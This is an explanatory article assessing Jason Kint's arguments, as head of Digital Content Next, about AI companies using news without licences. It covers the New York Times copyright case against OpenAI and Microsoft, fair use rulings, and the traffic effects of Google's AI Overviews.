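# Jason Kint on AI companies and news licensing

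## Who Jason Kint is and why he sees AI as an old fight with platforms

Jason Kint is the chief executive of Digital Content Next (DCN), a US trade association for companies that publish news and entertainment online. He argues that AI companies built their products on publishers' work without permission or payment, and that this continues a dispute publishers have had with Google and Facebook for more than a decade.

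He came to the job from the business side of media rather than from copyright law or machine learning. Digital Content Next's biography page, *Jason Kint*, lists executive posts from 1996 to 2007 running the websites of Sporting News and the Times Mirror magazines, then seven years in charge of sports at CBS Interactive.

Digital Content Next's *Current Members* has 48 entries, some of them divisions of the same company. They include The New York Times, The Washington Post, the Associated Press, The Guardian, News Corp and Condé Nast, as well as Major League Baseball, America's Test Kitchen and WebMD. Members pay annual dues. The association's *Membership Overview* describes its policy work as serving "the business interests of digital content companies".

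So Kint has a large interest in the outcome. The Times is suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Microsoft for copyright infringement. Digital Content Next's *Board of Directors* lists a Times executive and two from News Corp. Kint's essay on Google's search traffic, *Facts* (2025), names News Corp and The Guardian among the publishers that have made AI licensing deals. A ruling that AI companies need permission would benefit members that sue them as well as those that license work to them. DCN has also had its own business in advertising technology, an industry Kint often criticises. Nieman Lab's *Digital Content Next is launching an automated ad marketplace* (2016) reported that 27 publishers had joined TrustX, a nonprofit ad exchange that DCN set up.

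None of this makes him wrong. It does mean that his figures need checking against someone else's.

The best evidence of Kint's views is his signed essays on DCN's website, which run from at least 2018 to *AI's promise does not justify using any means to build it* (2026), about the latest motions in the OpenAI case. His remarks in the trade press are the next best evidence. He also posts often on social media, but a post is solid evidence only if a public page reproduces it.

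### How AI companies use news

To train a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, a company must first copy an enormous amount of text, then adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next word in that text well. Grounding happens later, when a user asks a question and the system fetches current web pages to draw on for its answer. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above the ordinary links on a search page, show such answers to people looking for a website. A publisher that depends on referral traffic (visits through links on other services) loses money if those people read the summary and don't click through to its site.

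Training and grounding leave a publisher with different things to sell. An AI company can train on an old archive once and keep the benefit, but grounding requires new pages every day.

US law permits some copying without a licence under a defence called fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much was copied, and the effect on the work's market. They have not agreed on whether AI training qualifies. A July 2026 summary by the law professor Jorge Contreras (Contreras, 2026) lists one ruling against fair use, now on appeal, and two that accepted training as fair use. In one of those two, a case against Meta, the judge thought training would usually not qualify but found that the authors who sued had not provided enough evidence. A licensing deal avoids the question because the AI company gets permission for stated uses of the content in exchange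 for money or services.

### "Five plain truths about AI"

Kint set out his position in *Five plain truths about AI* (August 2023), about nine months after ChatGPT appeared. He begins with two remarks he had overheard that week, and does not choose between them. One was that AI is an existential threat to media companies, and the other was that it is a bigger opportunity than the internet.

His opening "truth" is that the data behind large language models may well rest on "the most extensive violation of copyright in history". This confuses the amount of copying, which was plainly vast, with whether it broke the law, which nobody could have known at the time. The first US ruling on fair use and AI training data came in 2025, in Thomson Reuters v. Ross, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's note *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*. Kint later cited that case, in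 *What AI reveals about premium content* (2025), as confirming that training requires a licence. But Jenner & Block point out that Ross did not involve generative AI. It concerned a legal research tool that competed with the plaintiff's own.

Kint then turns to market power. He writes that it would be naive to rely on "the generosity of trillion-dollar companies" to keep talks about training separate from the needs of the media business as a whole. The sentence is tangled, but his point is probably about price. An AI company would like to buy training text as a single item. If that company also controls a publisher's search traffic and runs its ad auctions, a fee for the text alone leaves out most of what the publisher stands to lose. This is a good argument about Google, but it was a weaker one about OpenAI, which in 2023 had neither a search engine nor an ad exchange.

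Kint's third point, privacy, has little to do with licensing. He mentions Clearview AI, which scraped billions of images to build facial recognition, and Facebook's use of data brokers to train its ad targeting. He expects language models to exploit personal data in ways people would not approve of.

He then says that when publishers use AI themselves, stories that involve humans "at any point in the creative process" will need legal protection. That test is very generous, since it would cover an article that a machine wrote and an editor tidied. It would also suit members who want to use AI and still own the result.

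The last truth is that democracy needs a free press, so any discussion of AI must start and end with support for professional newsrooms. That may be true, but the argument applies to only some of DCN's members. A recipe site or a baseball league may have as good a copyright claim as a newspaper, but it can't make the same civic argument.

### From snippets to AI answers

Kint's quarrel with the platforms started with advertising. In Digiday's *GDPR is 'a significant risk to Facebook and Google'*, from April 2018, he said that DCN began "crunching numbers" in 2014 because middlemen seemed to be gaining more than anyone else in the market. By 2015 it was looking at how much of the growth went to Google and Facebook, which he called the duopoly. His best-known figure from those years, reported by Nieman Lab, was that all other companies together got one percent of the growth in digital advertising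 in the third quarter of 2016. A share of growth sounds starker here than a share of spending would. The same article put the two companies' share of spending at 71 percent in early 2017.

By January 2018, Kint had a general explanation for why platforms disappoint publishers. In *Hey Facebook and Google*, Kint (2018) wrote that platforms design for the "lowest-common denominator" publisher, and that their need to grow biases them towards their own products. At the time, Facebook supplied about 17% of visits to DCN members' sites, and Facebook and Google each shared less than 1% of their revenue with those members. He called this business as usual and did not think it was malicious.

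The AI essays put particular products into that frame:

- Search snippets, the short extracts under a link, came with the promise of traffic. Kint says they often satisfy the reader without a click.
- Accelerated Mobile Pages (AMP) was a Google format for pages that load fast on phones. Publishers rebuilt their pages to Google's specification, and Google served copies from its own servers.
- Instant Articles did something similar inside Facebook's app. Publishers gave Facebook "the benefit of the doubt" over it, Kint recalled, and by 2018 they no longer did.
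- Advertising technology promised publishers a buyer for every empty space on a page. Google came to run the software that manages the space, the exchange that auctions it and tools for the buyers.

Google's reply on that last item is that top news publishers using its Ad Manager software keep over 95% of the money from display ads on average, and that its own cut is at most about 30%, when a sale runs only through Google's tools. According to an internal Google document posted by the US Justice Department, the exchange's share is 20%. These figures address the charge that Google takes most of the money, but not a charge of control. A US court has since held that Google has illegal monopolies in ad exchanges and in publishers' ad software.

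Kint calls the sequence "a familiar pattern, with a dangerous twist", which is that AI results "don't just excerpt; they replace". He presents this as a difference of intent, but then describes an effect, that the reader stops at the answer. The effect is the better argument. A snippet still gave readers a piece of the publisher's article with a link, and an AMP page gave them the article itself. An AI answer can draw on ten articles and leave the reader no reason to open any of them.

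The comparison holds fairly well for AI Overviews, because publishers are dealing with the same company, Google, and still depend on its search results. Morrissey, who hosts the media podcast The Rebooting, says that under the old bargain, publishers let Google copy their pages, got visitors in return and showed them ads sold through Google's systems. With AI answers, Google still copies the pages but sends fewer visitors.

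The platform pattern, in which a company offers publishers a new format, wins their trust and then changes the terms, fits AI training much less well. OpenAI copied publishers' work first, and nobody had promised them anything. Some publishers then sued, while others sold licenses. Copying first may be worse than what the platforms did.

Instant Articles also fits poorly with Kint's claim that all these products "ended up centralizing control". Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalism Zero* recounts that Facebook began moving resources away from news in 2022, then closed Instant Articles and its newsletter service. Facebook also declined to renew payments for its news tab, a year after pledging $1 billion to journalism. Publishers learned that a platform can lose interest. Nieman Lab tells the same story about Apple, which courted magazines for the iPad and then mostly dropped the project.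 For a publisher weighing an AI deal, this history is arguably more useful than Kint's, since the money may stop.

### Does Google keep 90% of its advertising revenue?

In August 2025 Kint wrote that, over a decade, Google's ad revenue had gone from a 50/50 split with the rest of the web to "more than 90%" on Google's own properties. He had been slightly more careful a week earlier, writing that the share "just hit 90% for first time" in a post reproduced in PPC Land's *Google revenue shift reaches 90% as network advertising faces decline* (2025).

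Readers can check this in the quarterly accounts of Google's parent company, Alphabet (2025), where the "Network" line covers ads that Google places on other companies' sites and apps.

| Google advertising | Q2 2024 | Q2 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and other | $48.51bn | $54.19bn | +$5.68bn |
| YouTube | $8.66bn | $9.80bn | +$1.13bn |
| Network | $7.44bn | $7.35bn | −$0.09bn |
| Share on Google's own properties | 88.5% | 89.7% | +1.2 points |

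Google's own share was therefore 89.7%, so the post is right after rounding and the essay is slightly wrong. That error matters less than why the share rose. If Network revenue had stayed flat, the share would still have reached 89.6%, so growth in Search and YouTube accounted for over nine-tenths of that year's shift. These accounts aren't enough to confirm the even split that Kint starts from.

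Google's Network business also began shrinking too early for AI Overviews to have started the decline. In *Google's Shrinking Ad-Tech Business*, Peers counted eight straight quarters of decline by mid-2024, and Google launched AI Overviews in the US only in May of that year. AdExchanger's *Google profits dip but the cash machine is still roaring along* reported an earlier quarter, when Network was still growing, in which Network gained $369 million over the year before while Google's own properties gained $4.6 billion. Digiday attributes the shift to advertisers' growing preference for Search and YouTube.

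Sutton, on Kint's side, replies in *Explained* that the growth itself comes from diverting readers, because Google keeps them on its own page, shows them ads there and has no revenue to share. That could be true of some of the $5.68 billion, but revenue figures can't show how much because they don't record where readers would otherwise have gone. Network revenue is also a poor measure of how publishers are doing, since it includes ads in mobile apps and leaves out whatever publishers sell without Google. So although the 90% figure is good evidence of where Google's business is growing, it is weak evidence of what AI has taken from anyone.

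### Richard Gingras and other critics

The most direct critic of this history is Richard Gingras, who was Google's head of news for many years. He objects even to the word "platforms". In Digiday's *Google's Richard Gingras*, he contrasts Facebook, a "walled garden", with a search engine whose value depends on the open web.

His best argument is about the advertising newspapers lost. In an October 2025 interview with Coda Story, he said that around 1980 or 1990 four categories made up 80% of newspaper advertising. Classified ads, at 30%, went to online commerce sites, and department stores faded as shopping moved online. By his account, Google took neither, and two-thirds of its advertisers are small businesses that could never have afforded print. He also predicted that if the law made AI companies pay for what they crawl, they would sign deals with only a few big publishers and wire services.

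Gingras also told Sutton, in *There's no ad value in news but Google knows society will pay*, that the economic value of a news query to Google is "almost zero". He said that when Google removed news for two to three per cent of Canadian users, nobody noticed for ten days.

Kint replied that November. He says Google measures the value of news by what search ads earn next to news queries, which counts only what Google's ad system can sell. He argues that journalism must be worth something to AI companies, because they trained heavily on professional journalism and some now pay for it. He also mocks Gingras's regret over the $1.5 billion Google spent on news projects. He puts that spending at under 0.1% of about $2 trillion in revenue over ten years, and his arithmetic is right.

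Kint quotes Gingras as saying that serious news has "no value to consumers", but in the published transcript Sutton says those words in a question to Gingras. Gingras did not reject the claim outright, though he went on to say that news has societal value but lacks commercial value.

Kint has the stronger argument about the value of news to AI companies, at least in principle, because a chatbot that can't answer questions about this week is a worse product, regardless of how much ads beside a news search would earn. But he doesn't address newspapers' loss of classified ads, which Craigslist would have taken with or without Google. The monopoly rulings establish that Google broke the law, but not that it caused most of the industry's losses.

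Other critics agree with Kint that publishers are being treated unfairly but doubt that fighting it will help. In *Stop blaming Big Tech. Start rebuilding journalism*, Blecher (2026) calls the battle for AI compensation fair in principle but a dead end in practice, and wants publishers to build revenue from their audiences instead. Blecher used to run innovation at the Google News Initiative, Google's funding programme for publishers. Morrissey has no such history and calls AI training "rampant theft", but he is about as pessimistic. He says that dwelling on fairness feels good, but nobody is coming to save publishing.

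Kint once shared some of that doubt about outside help. In 2018 he wrote that hearings in Washington would not close the gap, and he hoped the platforms would work with publishers voluntarily. By August 2025 he was asking for audited click data, paid licences, and a way for sites to opt out of AI answers without affecting their search ranking. He also wanted regulators to treat AI Overviews as part of Google's search monopoly.

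## The copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Judge Sidney Stein in New York is now hearing its case along with four others from news publishers. On 4 September 2026 the publishers and both companies asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on questions where the important facts are not in dispute. Kint's essay on the motions came out four days later.

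Kint writes that "the ends can't justify the means," objecting that the companies defend the finished product and expect that defense to excuse every copy they made while building it.

### A separate defence for each copy

Kint says the publishers are suing over particular acts of copying, not the existence of AI. They object to four things: collecting the articles, training on them, fetching them for grounding, and reproducing them in answers. From what he could make out around the redactions, he thought OpenAI and Microsoft had also exchanged copies.

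Kint read the redactions correctly. PayAuthors, a site that tracks copyright filings, summarised a later version of the brief in *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026). The publishers allege that Microsoft gave OpenAI a copy of the index behind its Bing search engine between 2019 and 2022, then ran a crawler for OpenAI and told staff to keep it secret.

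The demand for separate defences is the soundest part of the essay, and hardly anyone in the case disputes it. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) defends training and grounding separately. Even the government, which backs OpenAI, accepts that each stage may raise its own copyright questions. In Bartz v. Anthropic, a 2025 case brought by book authors, Judge William Alsup ruled that training was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion.

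Separating the copies also helps OpenAI, which is a problem for Kint. Readers are most likely to skip a publisher's site when a chatbot fetches today's news for them, a process called grounding. If Stein judges training by itself, most of the harm from those lost visits falls under a different claim. OpenAI makes this argument in its reply to the publishers, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

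OpenAI also points out that over 95% of the Times articles at issue appeared before OpenAI was founded in 2015, and two-thirds before 1981. It cites a set of sports results from July 1941 as an example. It seems unlikely that anyone would cancel a subscription because a model had trained on those results.

### Warhol and substitution

Kint thinks substitution, the use of a copy in place of the original, should decide the case. He relies on Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith, which the Supreme Court decided in 2023 in favor of the photographer Lynn Goldsmith, by seven votes to two. Warhol had made a series of portraits from her photograph of the musician Prince, and decades later the foundation licensed one of them, "Orange Prince", to a magazine.

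Kint says the Warhol Foundation lost because its commercial use of Warhol's picture harmed the market for the photograph, but the Court decided only the first fair use factor, the purpose of the use. The foundation had sold a picture of Prince to illustrate a magazine story about Prince, and Goldsmith sold her photographs for the same purpose. The Court discussed substitution to explain why a shared purpose counts against the copier, but it made no finding on market harm.

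The *Warhol* decision still helps Kint, because the justices looked at one specific use and did not ask whether Warhol's art was new in general. By the same reasoning, a chatbot can be a remarkable invention and still serve an existing purpose when someone asks it for the news. The publishers say that both training and grounding share the original purpose of delivering news to readers, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). That is plausible for grounding but a stretch for training, because the same training also lets the model write computer code or plan a holiday.

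OpenAI argues that training is highly transformative, meaning that it uses the articles for a new purpose. It says the publishers wrote the articles for people to read, while OpenAI wanted the patterns of language and facts about the world in them. Its lawyers add that nobody owns facts and that ChatGPT generates its own wording for them.

OpenAI and Microsoft rely heavily on Authors Guild v. Google, a 2015 ruling on Google Books by the appeals court whose decisions bind Judge Stein. Google had copied whole books so that people could search them and see short extracts. The court accepted that a reader might find the fact they wanted in an extract and not buy the book, but held that copyright generally does not protect against such lost sales.

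The biggest weakness in Kint's argument is that he doesn't mention Google Books. Much of what publishers lose to chatbots is probably the kind of loss that ruling allowed, where a reader wanted only a fact, such as who won a game, and got it without the article. The precedent doesn't settle everything, because a chatbot's answer can be much longer than Google's extracts and may follow an article's wording or structure as well as its facts.

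OpenAI's fallback defense of grounding is that publishers consented by failing to opt out. It announced its browsing tool in March 2023 and explained how to block it. Times employees discussed the announcement on 1 April, but the paper waited nearly a year to block the tool. The publishers answer that copyright requires OpenAI to get permission first, and that they had objected through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing.

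### "A conversation with the internet"

In its brief, Microsoft says its AI assistant, Copilot, lets people have a "conversation with the internet about what it knows". Kint replies that it is reporters and editors who know things, not the internet, because publishers have paid for reporting, checking and legal review.

Kint is right about where news comes from, and his point is a good reason to want journalists paid, but it is weaker as a copyright argument. The Supreme Court held in Feist v. Rural Telephone (1991) that copyright does not reward the labour of gathering facts, and OpenAI quotes the ruling on its first page.

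Kint expects more from the evidence on WebText, a collection of web pages that OpenAI built to train GPT-2, one of ChatGPT's predecessors. The publishers say OpenAI's scraper favoured pages that people had selected. He thinks this alone may defeat the idea that the web is undifferentiated content, all of which AI companies must be free to use.

He did not need to wait for evidence that OpenAI valued some pages more than others, because the company's own papers had already shown it. OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2 says the company wanted pages that humans had filtered for quality, so it built a dataset called WebText from pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three points from users' votes. An expanded version of WebText made up about 4% of the text available for GPT-3 but 22% of the training mix.

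This damages OpenAI's case less than Kint hopes. Reddit users vote for pages on many subjects, so OpenAI can prefer good pages and still say, as it does, that it wanted broad text and did not target news. Choosing good material doesn't make the use less transformative either. But it does suggest that OpenAI valued quality, which matters for the price of a licence.

The publishers have weakened Kint's argument on price, though. In their October brief, they stress that the defendants' own experts admit the models did not need news articles to generalise. That helps to show the copying was unjustified, but it also gives AI companies an argument for paying less for licences.

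### 24 reproductions and 10.8 million articles

OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 cases of word-for-word reproduction, or one in about 830,000. The publishers' experts found similarly low rates. They also used more than 250 million prompts to try to force text out of the models, and got parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works.

The publishers claim infringement of 10.8 million articles. About six million come from the Times, the oldest from 1928. OpenAI replies that the publishers' own experts say only 6.3 million of the 10.8 million were in its training data, PPC Land reports.

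Both counts could be correct, because the 10.8 million articles are inputs and the 24 reproductions are outputs. A model could train on everything the Times ever published without repeating a sentence of it, and OpenAI would still need a defence for the copies it made for training. The rarity of verbatim output supports that defence because it suggests ChatGPT isn't giving users free copies of articles, but it doesn't show that OpenAI copied little.

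Neither number measures substitution. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a Times investigation and gets a good paraphrase may never open the article, yet that conversation would not be among the 24. The paraphrase may also be lawful. OpenAI quotes an earlier opinion in which Stein wrote that works are not "substantially similar" if they share only facts and ideas.

The 24 may not remain usable as evidence. In July 2026 the publishers asked Stein to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting chat logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search for the publishers' content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They want a finding that the full logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" reproduction, and The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026) asks Stein to bar OpenAI from arguing otherwise. While that request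 is pending, the publishers' own motion pursues the grounding and output claims only against Microsoft.

According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the publishers withdrew a study in October after OpenAI complained that their lawyers had funded it without disclosing it.

### Does growth at the Times show there was no harm?

Kint says OpenAI offers only two points as proof that it did no market harm, that Times traffic has grown and that the Times itself uses OpenAI's models. The public version of OpenAI's brief redacts the traffic figures but does report the Times's rising revenue and record subscriber numbers. Kint answers that company-wide growth cannot show what happened to the market for particular works.

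He is right about that. Visits to the Times could rise because of an election or its word games while fewer people read the articles that ChatGPT draws on. Growth also doesn't show how much faster traffic might have grown without ChatGPT. Company-wide figures for Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and is another plaintiff, also show little about ChatGPT's effect. OpenAI cites Ziff Davis's 3.5% revenue growth in 2025, but in August 2026 Ziff Davis wrote down the value of its health sites by $54.8 million as their advertising fell.

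But Kint leaves out OpenAI's better evidence. Avi Goldfarb, an economist working for OpenAI, used data on individual people to test whether starting to use ChatGPT changed how often they visited the publishers' sites, and found no effect. This test is much closer to the right question than a comparison of total traffic. OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticised the study without producing an analysis of their own. Because the study measures visits, it could not detect lost licence fees.

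Kint also says the companies must prove there was no harm, since fair use is a defence. That is the usual rule, but publishers would be unwise to rely on it after Kadrey v. Meta, which book authors lost largely because they lacked evidence. His demand for proof about specific works could also hurt publishers, who would struggle to show any harm to most of their older articles.

Kint has some support from the court on the Times's own use of AI. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang once refused to make the paper hand over material about that use because the companies had not shown that it was relevant to fair use, according to SDNY Blog's *New York Times AI Use Not Relevant to Microsoft's Fair Use Defense*.

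### Lost licence fees and the 2025 rulings

The publishers can also point to the loss of the fee that OpenAI would have paid for a licence. This argument has a circularity problem, because the Times was entitled to a training fee only if training is not fair use, which is what the court has to decide. If judges always count the fee, the copyright owner wins on market harm every time, but if they never count it, an AI company can ignore a working licensing market and then claim it did no damage.

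The three main rulings of 2025 did not agree on how to handle this.

| Case | What the company copied | Was training fair use? | Did a lost training fee count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | Summaries of legal points, for a rival research tool | No | Yes |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Books, both bought and pirated | Yes, though keeping pirated copies was not | No |
| Kadrey v. Meta | Books from pirate libraries | Yes, on the evidence those authors gave | No |

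Stein does not have to follow any of them. His own appeals court addressed the circularity in 1994, in a case about Texaco photocopying journal articles for its scientists. It counted lost licensing fees, but only from markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". So a real licensing market may count for more in New York than it did in the two California cases. OpenAI says that more than 20 publications have partnered with it, so it matters a good deal whether those contracts cover training or only access to current articles.

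The US Copyright Office took a similar position in the pre-publication version of its report on AI training, released in May 2025. It said unlicensed training weighs against fair use where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. It also thought grounding was less likely to be transformative when the answer summarises a news article. The report is advisory, and courts need not follow it.

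Kint has cited emails from the Kadrey case in which Meta staff feared that licensing even one book would weaken the company's fair use defence. If nobody buys a licence, everyone can say there is no market to harm, and the emails show how this circularity can shape a company's behaviour. But they don't prove that Meta owed anyone a fee, and Judge Vince Chhabria refused to count lost training fees as market harm. OpenAI has taken the risk those staff wanted to avoid by signing licensing deals while insisting that training needs no permission.

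Chhabria did offer publishers a way around the problem. He suggested that AI could harm a market by flooding it with cheap competing works, and that news might be especially vulnerable. The harm would be lost readers and sales, so the claim would not depend on a right to charge for training. The publishers now make this argument, and calculate that a million 500-word articles would cost about $6,800 to generate. They would still have to show that such articles take readers from them. Alsup rejected the theory in Bartz, comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well.

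Ross is the only one of the three cases with an appeal ruling. On 29 September 2026, three weeks after Kint's essay, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld the finding against Ross. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which Ross used the material for a very similar purpose and hoped to compete directly with its owner. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, presents the ruling as a warning to companies like OpenAI.

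The Ross ruling is some warning that courts will not excuse copying just because the copier built an AI. But Ross's tool only returned passages from judges' opinions, so the ruling doesn't support Kint's broad claim about training. It applies better to grounding, where a chatbot fetches an article and may answer the same question for the same reader.

### The Justice Department's brief

On 1 September 2026, three days before the motions, the US government filed a brief supporting OpenAI on training. Kint says the Justice Department "put its thumb on the scale", and calls the tactic industry lobbying disguised as national security policy. He summarises the government's reasoning as "China, China, China" and quotes Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer close to the Trump movement, who called the national security argument "un-American and absurd".

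National security is not one of the four fair use factors, so Kint is right that it cannot excuse copying by itself. But in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), the Department of Justice cites national security mainly to explain why the government cares about the case. The department then argues from ordinary copyright law that training is fair use, and calls Chhabria's reasoning on market harm "deeply flawed", according to IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026). Kint says little about these copyright arguments.

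Kint also only partly answers the government's concern about competition. The government warns that licence fees could leave training to the largest technology companies because nobody else could afford them. Kint says OpenAI and Microsoft can pay, which is surely true, but that doesn't show that a start-up or a university could. The government takes no position on whether a licensing system would be workable. It notes that publishers can sell access to live and paywalled material whether or not training is fair use.

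### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a ruling. OpenAI's running account of the case listed none in late November. In September, Axios reported in *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* that Stein would probably decide "in the coming months" whether all or part of the case should go to trial in 2027. Axios itself has a licensing deal with OpenAI.

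Outside groups have sent the court their views. OpenAI has published extracts from 20 supportive filings, including the government's. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that OpenAI left out a filing from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and backs neither side. Wikimedia thinks that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. If Stein agreed, publishers could charge when their current reporting is fetched and reproduced, but copyright would not entitle them to a fee for training on their archives.

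## Google, AI Overviews and the choice publishers do not have

A publisher that objects to what OpenAI does with its articles can block OpenAI's crawler (the program that collects web pages), sue the company or sell it a licence. Blocking that crawler doesn't affect how the publisher appears in Google Search. Kint argues that publishers can hardly block Google's crawler, because it collects pages for both Search and AI Overviews. This also weakens publishers in negotiations, since Google has little reason to pay for articles they can't withhold.

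*Forget it. Publishers can’t leave Google. That’s a problem* (Kint, 2026) responds to a run of articles asking whether publishers might quit Search altogether. Kint thinks the question is silly. Google handles about 89% of general search queries, and he calls it delusional to expect any investor to "fund a martyr". Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* reports one publishing executive as saying that pretty much every large publisher now has a model of what leaving would cost, though that doesn't mean they are close to leaving.

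### The controls Google already offers

One of the controls Google gives publishers is Google-Extended, a setting that keeps a site's pages out of training and grounding for Gemini, Google's chatbot, and Vertex, its platform for developers. The setting doesn't affect a site's place in Search, but it doesn't cover AI Overviews.

Google's opt-out from AI training also turned out to cover less training than its name suggests. In May 2025, during hearings on how to remedy Google's search monopoly, a Justice Department lawyer asked whether the search division, once Gemini moved into it, could train on content whose publishers had opted out. "Correct – for use in search," replied Eli Collins, a vice president at Google's AI lab DeepMind, according to *How Google forced publishers to accept AI scraping* (Tobitt, 2025). His answer confirmed that the division could train on this content but doesn't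 show how much of it the division had used.

The other control is a "nosnippet" tag, which limits what Google can show from a page, both in AI Overviews and under ordinary links. Google says the tag doesn't remove a site from Search. But in 2019, while arguing against legislation meant to help news publishers, Google described an experiment that reduced search previews to a title, a web address and video thumbnails. Traffic to news publishers fell by 45%. Kint therefore goes a little too far when he says that publishers can't opt out, but Google's experiment suggests that few could do so without losing a lot of traffic.

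In April 2024 Chetna Bindra, a product director at Google, prepared slides on the choices the company might give publishers. One was to let them refuse grounding and stay in Search, which the slides marked as a "hard red line". The preferred plan was to extend the nosnippet tag to cover grounding and "silently update" the rules. Staff were not to tell publishers that the tag opted them out of grounding, because grounding was "evolving into a space for monetisation".

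These slides support Kint better than any of his traffic figures do. Google's managers had evidently considered a separate opt-out and decided against it, though the company may be right when it says AI is integral to how Search works.

### What DCN's survey can show

Kint's traffic evidence comes from a DCN survey of 19 member companies. It compared their visits from Google Search over eight weeks in May and June 2025 with the year before.

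| | Companies | Median change | Worst week |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 12 | −7% | −16% (week of 25 May) |
| Non-news | 7 | −14% | −17% (week of 22 June) |
| All | 19 | −10% | not published |

Declines outnumbered gains by two to one, and most were between 1% and 25%. Kint correctly reported the 10% median, but some people have since mistaken the 25% figure for the typical loss. Digiday's headline was *Google AI Overviews linked to 25% drop in publisher referral traffic*, and *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI* (Singh, 2026) cites that article for an estimated decline of around 25%.

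He told Digiday that AI Overviews directly caused the losses, and many of the publishers said the same. The survey is decent evidence that Google sent these companies fewer readers, but it can't establish why. It has no comparison group of similar sites whose readers saw no AI Overviews, so the losses could also have come from a change in Google's rankings, readers moving to ChatGPT or a quieter year for news. The worst week for news brands was compared with the week in 2024 when a New York jury convicted Donald Trump, which probably accounts for some of that 16%.

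The survey also lacks a baseline from before AI Overviews. It compares their first weeks with a period a year later, when they were more common, so if anything it would understate their effect. However, only 19 of DCN's roughly 40 member companies took part, and those with losses to report may have been more likely to respond.

The gap between news and non-news losses is the only hint about cause. DCN's members say that breaking news is still somewhat protected from AI Overviews, so if the summaries caused the losses, entertainment and reference sites should have lost more than newspapers, and they did. This is weak evidence, because one of the groups has only seven companies.

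### Pew's click rates and Google's "higher-quality clicks"

Kint also relies on a Pew Research Center study of about 900 Americans' Google searches in March 2025. People who saw an AI summary clicked on an ordinary result 8% of the time, compared with 15% for people who saw none. Nolan (2025) reports in *Google's AI Overviews are cutting off the oxygen to the web* that people were also more likely to stop browsing after a search with a summary (just over a quarter of searches) than after one without (16%).

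Pew at least compares searches with and without summaries, but the two groups contain different kinds of searches. Google showed summaries on 8% of searches of one or two words and on 53% of those with ten or more. Someone who types a newspaper's name wants its website, while a person asking a ten-word question may want a single fact and might not have clicked on anything in 2023 either.

If the summaries caused the whole gap in click rates, though, they would have lowered the average rate from 15% to about 13.7%, because they appeared on 18% of the searches in the study (18% of 8 plus 82% of 15). That is a fall of roughly 8%, close to DCN's median of 10%. Kint's explanation is therefore plausible in size, but this calculation assumes that the summaries caused the gap, which is the point in dispute.

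Google responded on 6 August 2025 in a blog post claiming that AI was bringing "more queries and higher-quality clicks". Liz Reid, the head of Search, wrote that outside studies wrongly suggested dramatic declines in total traffic. Kint called the post unsupported by data and "arguably gaslighting".

Kint had a point about the data, but his survey doesn't refute Reid, who was talking about traffic to all websites. Nineteen publishers could lose readers while Reddit gained them. "Higher-quality clicks" also help DCN's members little, because they get 78% of their digital revenue from advertising. A reader who stays longer may be worth more to a site that sells subscriptions, but advertising revenue depends mostly on the number of visitors.

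Some of the clearest evidence is a single example from the Professional Publishers Association, a UK trade body. One of its members had a page on how to get rid of an insect. Over a year, the page stayed on Google's first page of results and about as many people saw the link, but the share who clicked fell from 5.1% to 0.6%. That rules out a lower ranking or less interest in the insect as the cause. But a trade body chose the example, so it may not be typical.

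### From 25% to 23%

A year after the survey, Kint reported that search supplied about 23% of visits to a representative set of DCN members, down from 25% the year before, and that over 90% of those search visits came from Google.

A fall in search's share of traffic from 25% to 23% doesn't show how many search visits a publisher lost, because the share also depends on the rest of its traffic. A publisher that had 100 visits, 25 of them from search, would now get 23 from search if its total were unchanged, a fall of 8%. If its total had dropped to 95, it would get 21.85, a fall of about 12.6%. If its total had grown by 9%, it would have lost no search visits. Kint says Google traffic has been falling for two years, so growth on that scale seems unlikely, but he doesn't give the totals.

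If search brought a quarter of all visits, the 10% fall in search traffic in the 2025 survey means the typical member lost about 2.5% of its total traffic. A publisher that depends on advertising would notice that loss, but it hardly justifies Kint's word "damning". Some companies have fared far worse than the median. People Inc., a large publisher with many brands, reported a loss of 800 million Google visits between early 2024 and early 2026.

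### Four demands and the UK opt-out

In his August 2025 essay, Kint demanded four things: audited click data, split by type of query, subject and place; an opt-out from AI answers that does not affect search ranking; paid licences; and regulation of AI Overviews as part of Google's search monopoly.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has come closest to granting the opt-out. In June 2026 it ordered Google to let publishers opt out of AI training, AI Overviews, AI Mode (a more conversational version of search) and the AI summaries in Discover, Google's news feed. Google has nine months to comply, until about March 2027, and says it will offer the opt-out worldwide.

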